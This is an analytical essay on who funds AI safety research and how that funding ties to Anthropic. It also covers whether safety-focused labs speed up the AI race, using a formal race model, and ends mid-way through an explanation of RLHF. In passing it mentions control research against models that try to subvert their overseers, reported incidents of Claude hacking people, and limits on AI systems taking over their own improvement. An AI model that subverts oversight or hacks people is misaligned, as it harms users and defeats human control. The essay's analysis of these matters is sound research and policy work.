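# AI Safety Questions That Frontier Developers and Major Funders May Prefer Not to See Studied

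## Who pays for AI safety research, and what makes a question unwelcome

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Technical researchers test whether a model can help a novice build a pathogen or break into a network, look for signs that models deceive their users, and design controls meant to hold even when a model works against them. Policy researchers study questions such as what governments should require of the companies that build these systems. The companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers, and they run their own safety teams. A handful of philanthropic funders supply most of the grants for research outside these companies.

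This arrangement raises an old worry about science, that funders may prefer some questions to others. In AI, the worry applies to whether companies founded for the sake of safety speed up the race they warn about, and whether a celebrated training method mainly made products better. It also applies to outsiders' ratings of developers' safety policies, the terms on which outside evaluators work inside companies, research on pausing or slowing development, the effects of chat assistants on their users, and the funders themselves, including how freely anyone can criticise them. In each case, somebody with money or standing at stake would dislike one of the possible answers. It is much harder to establish whether that dislike has kept the question from being studied.

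### Who does the work, and on whose money

Developers pay their own safety staff. Nonprofits, universities, think tanks and a few government bodies also do safety work. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, lists some of its past grants in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It supported Percy Liang at Stanford University in creating Cybench, a test of hacking skill that evaluators run on models before release. Another grantee, the nonprofit Redwood Research, developed safeguards against models that try to subvert their overseers, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, now hosts similar work. Other grantees include Epoch AI, which publishes data on the growth of models and computing power, and the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security, which study how to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained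 model, from theft. The list also includes MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors. MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at the developers.

Public and private funding overlap. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an unsigned essay in the newsletter *Inside the Black Box*, notes that the US National Science Foundation runs its $10.9 million AI safety programme with Coefficient.

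Grants are the only part of AI safety research funding that outsiders can count. The figures in the table come from public grant lists, announcements and job advertisements as of mid-2026, and several are guesses.

| Funder | What stands behind it | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | 60 | 350 |
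| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 10 | 10 |
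| Manifund | An open platform for small, fast grants | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | A training organisation, new to grantmaking | 0 | 4 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A fund for individuals and new projects | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 554 | 1,793 |

Coefficient's $400 million is 72 percent of the 2025 total. Its share would fall to 56 percent in 2026, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation expect to grow even faster than it does.

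Both percentages are rough. Some money is counted twice because Coefficient funds BlueDot, which makes its own grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund passes some of its money through Manifund. The figures for the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund use a single yearly estimate for both years. Longview's 2026 figure assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. Coefficient's 2025 figure covers only its public grants, so its true share could be higher. Its share could also be lower, because the field may have received more money in total. Coefficient estimated climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about twenty times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies they gave AI safety $450 million to $750 million in 2024, before the growth of 2025. If the 2025 total was $750 million, Coefficient supplied 53 percent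 of it.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives a much lower estimate, 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding since 2017. This estimate deserves little weight because the essay uses $336 million both for Coefficient's AI safety grants since 2017 and for its total giving to all causes since 2011. Coefficient's public AI safety grants in 2025 alone exceeded that amount.

These figures are all shares of philanthropic grants. The table excludes government budgets and developers' spending on their own safety teams. A company may still have a team working on a question that no foundation will fund.

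A nonprofit, though, can depend on philanthropic grants for nearly all of its income. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found from tax filings that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while Redwood kept spending $2.9 million a year from savings. Coefficient Giving had granted Redwood about $25 million in total. The filing does not name the donors behind the drop, which may just be a gap between two large grants. Even so, an organisation with such uneven income has reason to think about what its next funder will like. Coefficient says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, and it has at times offered to match other donors' gifts to help them do this.

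Nonprofits also differ over whether to take money from the AI industry. Epoch AI accepts it from large developers, while METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, refuses it. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI have published no policy on gifts from developers' employees. These details come from *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 article in Transformer, a news site that discloses Coefficient as its primary funder.

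### The main funder's ties to Anthropic

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It advises donors on where to give, and its largest donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures held $7.9 billion in assets in June 2024 and had paid out $377 million across all causes over the previous twelve months, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Coefficient's grantees study the conduct of companies including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety.

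Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, he said that he is an observer on Anthropic's board, a role that normally lets a person attend meetings without a vote, and that he and his wife were early donors to OpenAI. He said this involved a real tension that he did not feel he had resolved. He meant that work to extend what AI systems can do, and even safety research, may produce dangerous capabilities; he was not talking about conflicts of interest in grantmaking. But he also described himself as a chair of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient. He said he had stepped down as chief executive of his software company, Asana, probably above all because five years of watching AI develop had convinced him that he had to focus on it. He added that he used to disagree with Open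 Philanthropy's programme officers but didn't have time to pursue the argument. An observer on Anthropic's board therefore takes part in discussions about what Coefficient should fund.

It is less clear how much of Anthropic he or the foundation now owns. The figures in circulation come from social media and can't be confirmed from the foundation's published totals. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, its tax return for the year to June 2023, lists $2.4 billion in corporate stock and $2.3 billion in "other" investments. The foundation also reported that it had held more than 2 percent of at least one business, but neither the balance sheet nor that answer identifies a company.

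Even a very small holding in Anthropic would matter at its present price. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. One tenth of one percent would therefore be worth $1.5 billion, or 1.5 times what Coefficient expects to grant for AI safety in the whole year. If a charity holds the shares, Moskovitz and Tuna gain nothing personally when the price rises, but the budget for future grants grows, which is still an interest in Anthropic's share price.

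The foundation may have another financial link to Anthropic through its third director, Divesh Makan, who serves alongside Tuna and Moskovitz. Someone of the same name is a partner at ICONIQ, the investment firm that led Anthropic's Series F funding round in 2025, and praised the company in a press release on Goldman Sachs's website. If they are the same person, as the name suggests, two of the foundation's three directors have had a professional stake in how Anthropic fares.

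The personal tie is better documented. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. She now also chairs the company's board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed to sell shares to the public. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, as the company confirmed to Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. Before that he had shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive, and had served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. His job includes the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Transformer reported that he led the rewriting of this policy in early 2026. Coefficient's co-founder therefore helps write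 rules that Coefficient's grantees examine. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is hostile to the whole arrangement, found no evidence that his job had influenced any grant, but objects that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence.

Other funders have such ties too. According to the same essay, Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021 and is also a board observer there. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI. Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the OpenAI Foundation together account for about 71 percent of the money expected in 2026. However, their ties give them different interests. A finding that damages OpenAI does not threaten an Anthropic shareholder and might even please one, so these interests could as easily lead to too much research on a rival company's faults as too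 little on the faults of a company the funder has ties to.

### Undone science

Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the sociological term "undone science" for areas of research that remain unfunded, incomplete or generally ignored, although social movements or civil society organisations often identify them as worth more study. *Undone Science* draws on four case studies and argues that these gaps are part of a wider struggle in which groups compete to get their own research agendas carried out and some kinds of knowledge systematically fail to appear. Hess, one of the co-authors, later wrote a book with the same main title that connects the idea to the study of movements that try to change whole industries.

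The definition covers only research that somebody outside the funding institutions is asking for, so a topic that nobody has thought of does not qualify. It applies whether the research is undone because a powerful party feared the result, because the methods do not exist, or because the people calling for it have overrated it.

Unwelcome questions are a narrower category. A question is unwelcome if a plausible answer would make a developer or funder lose money, reputation or influence. That answer need not be true, or even likely, as long as a sensible employee reading the proposal could see how the study might end badly for their employer. Much undone science is not unwelcome to anyone, and many questions that are unwelcome still get studied at length.

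### Interest, supply and cause

A critic who blames funders for a gap in research must show three things. The first is interest, meaning who would dislike which answer and what they would lose. This is usually easy to show, and critics often stop there.

The next consideration is supply, meaning how much work on the question exists and who paid for it. Counting papers isn't enough, because one good study with independent funding may answer a question about a developer better than a dozen by the developer's own staff. Most questions in a field this young have had little attention, so the useful comparison is with a question of similar difficulty and importance that no developer or funder objects to.

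Cause is the hardest to show, since it requires evidence that interest, rather than lack of merit, produced the gap. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing her organisation money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal alone cannot prove this, since funders refuse most of what they see. A document or witness account showing the real reason for a decision would be better evidence. A change of treatment after a change of interest would also count, for instance if a foundation began to fund a company's critics after selling its shares in that company.

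A funder may benefit when a study isn't done and still have a sound reason to reject it. Suppose that a developer's shares began trading last month, and an economist asks a foundation that owns some of them to pay for a study of whether the developer's public warnings about dangerous AI raise its share price. Nobody has published such a study, and a finding that they do would embarrass the company and, through it, the foundation. The foundation declines. However, the company has issued only two warnings since it listed, too few to distinguish an effect on the share price from chance, so a reviewer who owned no shares would also have rejected the proposal. The refusal would suggest self-interest if the foundation had, in the same month, funded the same study of a rival company with just as little data.

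Real gaps often have even more mundane explanations. Coefficient Giving concedes that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the value of technical safety research, and that it was catching up in 2025. Developers welcome technical safety research about as much as any outside work. If the field's main funder could underfund that research because it was slow, it could underfund an unwelcome question for the same reason, and outsiders couldn't distinguish this from deliberate avoidance.

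### Four ways a question goes unstudied

The evidence for cause depends on where the work stopped, and it can stop in four places.

A refused grant is the most visible case, because the applicant can talk about it. In May 2026 the founder of Coordinal Research, which built tools for AI safety work, published an account of the company's failure. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* uses that account to show what it is like to depend on one funder. Coefficient had declined the founder's request for $1 million, and developers released features similar to his. He concluded that the funding system produces too little of the work the field most needs. One could equally conclude that Coefficient was right not to fund what companies would build anyway. No developer stood to lose from his project, so the case shows how much power one funder has, but it is not evidence that a question was unwelcome. The decision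 to refuse can also be made by someone the applicant never deals with. Coefficient sometimes recommends opportunities that Good Ventures then declines, and it gives some conservative policy groups as an example.

Blocked publication happens after the work is done, when somebody with authority over the author keeps it from appearing. Employers, and therefore developers, hold most of this power; a foundation that supports a university laboratory seldom has it. Outsiders who obtain the draft can judge its quality, which makes it easier to establish why a paper was blocked than why a grant was refused. But it is hard to get the draft or find a former employee willing to describe it. Companies also have legitimate reasons to hold papers back. A paper on how to get a model to give instructions for making a pathogen should probably stay unpublished. A paper that would help competitors is a harder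 case, because commercial secrecy is itself one of the interests in question.

A developer can also prevent a study by withholding data. Only the company has the records of how people use its products and the models it has not yet released, so a researcher with money, skill and an independent employer may still be unable to do the work. More philanthropic money does not solve this. Even METR can evaluate unreleased models only because companies choose to give it access; no law requires them to. Privacy and security are real grounds for refusal, though one can ask whether the company offered a less sensitive alternative, such as summary statistics or supervised access on its premises.

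Finally, researchers may never propose the study because they expect a refusal, hope to work for the developer one day, or have friends there. The founder of Coordinal described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Transformer's article on the money expected from Anthropic's shares quotes Karnofsky as writing that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. In such a setting, researchers may hold back without being warned. But they also leave questions alone because they find them dull, too political, or impossible to answer with the methods they know. Dropped ideas leave no trace, whether researchers dropped them for these reasons or out of caution.

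Anonymous surveys could reveal some of this. A new funder with no ties to any developer could also help by offering money for a question that others seem to avoid. Many good proposals would suggest that researchers had been holding back. A weak response would be harder to interpret, because researchers who expect to need Coefficient's money in three years may avoid the new funder too.

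## Do safety-focused companies speed up the AI race?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and started another company to build the same technology. Critics ask whether that made the danger worse. The question also applies to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, but most of the argument is about Anthropic.

"Speeding up the race" can mean that powerful AI arrives sooner or that companies take less care while building it, and either can happen without the other. If OpenAI cuts a month of safety testing from its next model because a rival has launched, it is taking less care, but the underlying technology is no further along. The technology does advance faster if Anthropic finds a better training method and others copy it, even if no company skips a safety test.

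### Race to the top

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety*, an early statement of its strategy, that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. If other companies will build powerful AI anyway, it matters how carefully each of them does so. Safety researchers also need strong models to study, because results from a weak model may not hold for a much more capable one. According to a second-hand account in a forum discussion, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one employee said the company wanted to stay near the front so that its experiments would remain relevant, but not at the very front, where it would accelerate the race.

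The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), has since given a more ambitious justification in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company leads its rivals to improve their practices. He argues that other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its good practices also attract staff and sometimes customers, which gives rivals a commercial reason to match them. Its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Amodei stresses that he does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

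Amodei's main example is hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also acknowledges that although the race to the top works best for the leading company, being ahead "also accelerates the field". He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In September 2026, however, he called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

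In October 2026 Amodei publicly defended this theory against Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post, reproduces the exchange. Calvin had listed nine things that seemed to him at odds with Anthropic's stated purpose. Four concerned the company's pace: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude "leading" 26 percent of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research. Two concerned its frameworks. Anthropic's safety framework no longer included a promise to stop if the company could not show that risks were acceptable, and Anthropic had a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance. The other three were a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked people, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft bill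 that would have overridden parts of state law.

Amodei replied that the first four were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace. He defended the changes to the frameworks as necessary flexibility and said Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He then listed things Anthropic had done in the past year at a high commercial cost. It had backed SB 53, California's AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had also put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed a model called Mythos, clashed with the US Department of War, and refused to sell to companies based in China.

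Sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say, though Mowshowitz thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic's effect on the race, because a company can make real sacrifices and still leave the industry moving faster than it would have without that company. Delaying Mythos is the item on Amodei's list that bears most directly on how fast the field moves, but its effect depends on whether rivals used the time to be careful or to catch up.

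Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, after almost seven years at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he says he thinks frontier developers are unusually well placed to do some useful things, such as testing alignment methods on the strongest models, setting good norms for the industry and showing governments credible evidence of danger. He judges that the value of these outweighs Anthropic's part in worsening the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

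Carlsmith warns in a footnote that this thought experiment must account for what Anthropic's current staff would otherwise be doing. That is the hardest part of the comparison. If they would all be at OpenAI, building the same products with less influence over safety, Anthropic's existence looks like a gain. If many of them would be in government or at independent institutes, it looks much worse. Carlsmith is also wary of counting on Anthropic to act well when doing so would severely damage its business, so he can claim only benefits that the company can fairly easily afford.

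Carlsmith also qualifies his support heavily in other ways. He thinks the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future is in double digits, and believes that a wiser world wouldn't let any company, including Anthropic, build superintelligence with present knowledge. He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone, because some competitors would carry on regardless. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the post, and he showed it to the communications staff of both employers before publishing it. Much of the post gives reasons not to trust Anthropic too far, so it doesn't read like advertising, but its conclusion is still a judgement about a world nobody has observed.

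### How a careful company could make the race worse

The simplest worry is that Anthropic is one more competitor. With more companies close to the frontier, each has a smaller lead, and so less time to be cautious before a rival catches up. This argument depends on whether Anthropic added a competitor or took a place that somebody else would have filled. The money that built Anthropic might have gone to OpenAI, or to a new company with no interest in safety.

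Another worry is that competition leads companies to release products sooner. Even an executive who doesn't care about catastrophe has ordinary reasons to delay a product, such as bugs and weak security. But once a rival launches, a company that delays can lose customers. The writer who relayed the employee's remark about staying near the front feared that OpenAI and Anthropic were already adding to the hype and speeding up progress by racing each other. Anthropic can create this pressure without being ahead, by offering a model about as good as OpenAI's at a lower price.

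Anthropic's reputation for safety may help it grow. The reputation attracts people who would hesitate to work for another developer, and some of their work makes Claude a better product. Carlsmith lists the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic among the reasons the company might be harmful, and he worries that joining it, as he did, suggests more approval than he feels. Amodei relies on the same recruiting advantage, which may give rivals a reason to copy Anthropic's responsible practices. But the researchers it attracts also strengthen a company that those rivals have to keep up with.

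The last mechanism can work even without rivals. If Claude does a growing share of the work of building the next Claude, progress can accelerate inside one company. Calvin's points about AI-led research apply here. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) also reports the finding that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei calls such work ordinary business, and he is right that a frontier developer could hardly compete without it. Critics object because this ordinary business among frontier developers is what makes up the race. Amodei accepts that there is a danger, and the legislation he proposed in November 2026 includes speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over their own improvement entirely.

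### A model of the race

Some of these arguments are clearer in mathematical form. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published eight years before Anthropic was founded, models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

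A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the next team by a margin Δ. The leader's safety level follows in a few steps:

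1. The leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ.
2. If the follower overtakes, its own AI succeeds with a probability just under *s* − Δ, so that is the most it can expect to gain.
3. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
4. The follower therefore stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

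The leader wants its AI to work, so it picks the highest safety level that still keeps the follower from overtaking it. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, that level is the lead divided by the follower's enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 0.6. If a new company enters and halves the lead to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 0.8. If enmity also halves, to 0.25, safety and risk return to their original levels. A critic of Anthropic can point to the smaller lead and a defender to the lower enmity, but the risk in the model depends on which of the two falls by the larger proportion.

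The formula gives the safest stable outcome, but less safe outcomes can also be stable. In the original example, if the follower has already cut its safety to 0.05, the leader must lower its own to 0.25 to stay ahead, and neither team gains by changing its safety level alone. So teams that have already cut safety can remain at those low levels even when their capabilities and attitudes would permit more caution.

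When everyone's capabilities are known, only the gap between the top two teams affects safety. A company in third place does no harm by competing, and one that pulls far ahead increases safety. A company does the most harm when it is just behind the leader or just ahead of the former leader. By this reasoning, staying near the front but not at it, as the Anthropic employee reportedly recommended, could be the worst choice.

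Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when no one knows in advance which team will lead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is low, cutting corners matters more than capability. The table uses their formulas with µ = 0.4.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Three teams, enmity 0.5 | Three teams, enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
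| No team's capability | 60% | 73% | 47% |
| Only its own capability | 82% | 85% | 80% |
| Every team's capability | 73% | 80% | 61% |

A third team raises the risk of disaster in every row, but halving the enmity lowers it by more. The risk is also lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. That is awkward for a strategy that relies on publishing detailed reports about models, since a report on what a model could do wrong also shows competitors how capable it is. These results depend on the numbers chosen. If skill matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability, an extra team lowers the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

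The model leaves out the main benefit that Amodei claims, which is that one company's published methods make safety easier for all. Suppose new methods halve the speed that every team loses by taking precautions. The follower must then give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, so the leader can keep twice as much. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 instead of 0.2. A company that halved both the lead and the speed lost to precautions would leave the risk unchanged.

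Anthropic's effect on enmity is harder to judge. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Anthropic began when a group left another company, which is the opposite of a merger. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which amounts to high enmity toward one kind of competitor. But if OpenAI's staff believe that Anthropic would use powerful AI well, they have less reason to take risks to beat it.

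The model concerns how much care the winner takes, so it has no bearing on when powerful AI arrives. It also assumes a single race with one winner. Real developers have released many AI models in succession and can change course after a near miss.

### What happened when Anthropic held back, and when it stopped

Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic made sacrifices in the past to avoid pushing the frontier, and takes this as a sign that its reluctance was genuine. Anthropic's restraint alone achieved little, because the chatbot boom began without Claude. But Anthropic gave up the chance to be first and still went on to a record stock market listing, which counts against the idea that holding back is ruinous.

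The dispute sharpened in March 2024, when Anthropic released the Claude 3 models and advertised them as setting new industry benchmarks. Some people had believed the company would not do this. According to a forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Amodei had given Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post adds that this was the company's general attitude around 2022 but never a firm public commitment.

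Defenders answered that Claude 3 had not advanced the frontier much. A commenter in the thread *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* pointed out that, except on one test of hard science questions, Claude 3 scored little better than the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, and worse than a later version. The commenter also thought Anthropic had come closer to saying it would stay on the frontier than to saying it would stay behind it.

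This is a fair answer to the charge of a broken promise, but it doesn't answer the charge of worsening the race and may even strengthen it. OpenAI had more to fear from a Claude that customers could use in place of GPT-4 than from one that was a year behind. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a rival reduces safety more when it is level with the leader than when it is far behind, whether or not it has made any technical advance.

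Carlsmith distinguishes between breaking a promise and benefiting from a sincere reluctance that later gave way. He would count a broken promise as a reason to expect Anthropic to break others. But even sincere reluctance may have helped Anthropic win the trust of investors and safety researchers, and the company kept the benefits when its policy changed.

The safety framework changed in a similar way. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer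 would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published with the research organisation GovAI, shows that the old promise to pause was weaker than it looked, because earlier versions of the policy already contained an escape clause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second also allowed this if any competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, but they regretted losing the commitment because breaking it would have drawn public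 scrutiny and an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. Many outsiders who follow the company closely are harsher and consider the revision a broken commitment, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

The new policy closely resembles the race model. Anthropic promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its capable rivals can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs. It has made no general promise to wait in any other case.

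Anthropic says it cannot pause because rivals would get ahead. If this reasoning is sound, it also applies to OpenAI and other companies, whose rivals include Anthropic. Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause commitment therefore implies that a capable Anthropic makes it harder for others to pause. Anthropic can reply that several other companies would exert the same pressure if it vanished. That may be true, but Anthropic's share of the harm would then be small rather than zero, and its restraint would also be less valuable.

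The best evidence for the race to the top is that rivals adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. In a post assessing its own theory, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months of the first version of its framework. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now published one, and note that California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks in their rules.

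The sequence of events alone doesn't show that Anthropic caused this. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could also explain it. Governments were asking for such documents at the time, and sixteen companies promised to publish them at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. A company that signed in Seoul might have written a framework even without Anthropic's example, but it might have been vaguer if no company had shown that specific thresholds were possible. Copied details would be better evidence of influence than the existence of a document. Anthropic says that some companies have deployed filters for bioweapon-related content like its own. This is closer to the right kind of evidence because those companies' engineers could say where they got the design.

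Anthropic's example could also lead other companies to weaken their safety commitments. Williams and Freund worry that they will treat the 2026 revision as an excuse to do so without adding the risk reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced alongside it. If Anthropic deserves credit for the first wave of frameworks, it would also deserve blame for a wave of weaker ones. Anthropic concedes that another part of its plan failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed one, and governments acted slowly.

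### Who has studied this, and what would settle it

A finding that Anthropic sped up the race would undermine the reason it gives for existing and weaken the loyalty of employees who joined for that reason. Coefficient would also dislike this finding because of its ties to the company. Both would welcome a finding that Anthropic did not speed up the race. Other groups have the opposite interest. OpenAI might enjoy seeing its rival embarrassed, and campaigners for a pause already believe that Anthropic makes things worse.

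Much of the debate takes place in forum posts, newsletters and comment threads. The race model came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, long before Anthropic existed. Anthropic paid for the assessment of its own theory. Carlsmith wrote while moving from the main funder to the company, and GovAI, which published the analysis by Williams and Freund, has received grants from the same funder. Mowshowitz and Dubach publish on their own sites. These writers disagree with one another and several criticise Anthropic severely, so the company's ties have not kept the subject out of public discussion. But none of these works measures how much Anthropic changed any rival's behaviour.

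That missing measurement is not good evidence of suppression. The critics here point to financial and personal ties, not to a refused grant or a blocked paper. There is some reason to suspect that researchers hold back. Carlsmith mentions that one downside of gathering so many safety researchers at Anthropic is that it may make people less willing to speak out against the company, though he doesn't say how often this happens. A simpler explanation is that the developers hold the necessary records, and that there have been too few major launches for a study of public data to detect anything but a very large effect.

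The most useful records would be release schedules. For each model, a researcher would need the date training ended, the planned and actual release dates, and the number of days spent on safety testing. Suppose OpenAI had planned 60 days of testing for a coding model but cut this to 40 after Anthropic launched a better one without warning. Suppose also that OpenAI kept the full 60 days for a video generator it was preparing at the same time, in a market where Anthropic did not compete. Competition would then be the likely cause of the cut. The researcher would next check whether OpenAI also shortened testing after similar launches by Google. If it did so by as much, OpenAI would probably have faced much the same pressure without Anthropic, and Anthropic's own contribution to the race would be smaller than its critics believe.

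Dated internal drafts from OpenAI and Google DeepMind could show whether either company had begun writing a safety framework before September 2023. Interviews with the people who wrote those drafts would help, although employees may be reluctant to credit a competitor or admit that they acted under government pressure.

Anthropic could supply other evidence without any rival's cooperation. It could use its hiring records to count how many of its researchers had turned down offers from OpenAI or Google, and how many came from universities, nonprofits or government. Those counts would help fill in the missing part of Carlsmith's comparison. The company could also list, with dates, the practices that candidates gave as their reason for joining, so that outsiders could check whether rivals adopted those practices soon afterwards, as Amodei says they did. It could publish all of this as totals,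 without naming candidates.

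## Did training on human preferences mainly make AI more capable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for preference-based training, trains a model on people's choices between its answers. Safety researchers, mostly at OpenAI, developed it in the years before some of them left to found Anthropic. They meant it as a first step toward AI systems that do what people want, but critics say it mainly gave companies something to sell. Its effect, like Anthropic's effect on the race, is hard to judge because nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without it.

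That charge combines several kinds of "capability". Training on human preferences clearly made models more useful to the people giving them instructions. In early models, it raised scores on some tests of knowledge and reasoning and lowered them on others. People still dispute how much money and competition it brought into the industry.

### From people's choices to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet, which does not teach it to follow instructions. When researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it produced more story prompts instead of a story. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI changed this behaviour with the help of about 40 contractors:

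1. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 requests for this step.
2. The model then produces several answers to each of 33,000 requests, and contractors rank them. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits these rankings.
3. The first model answers another 31,000 requests. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

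The reward model's scores have meaning only in comparison with each other. If one answer scores higher than another by a gap *d*, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

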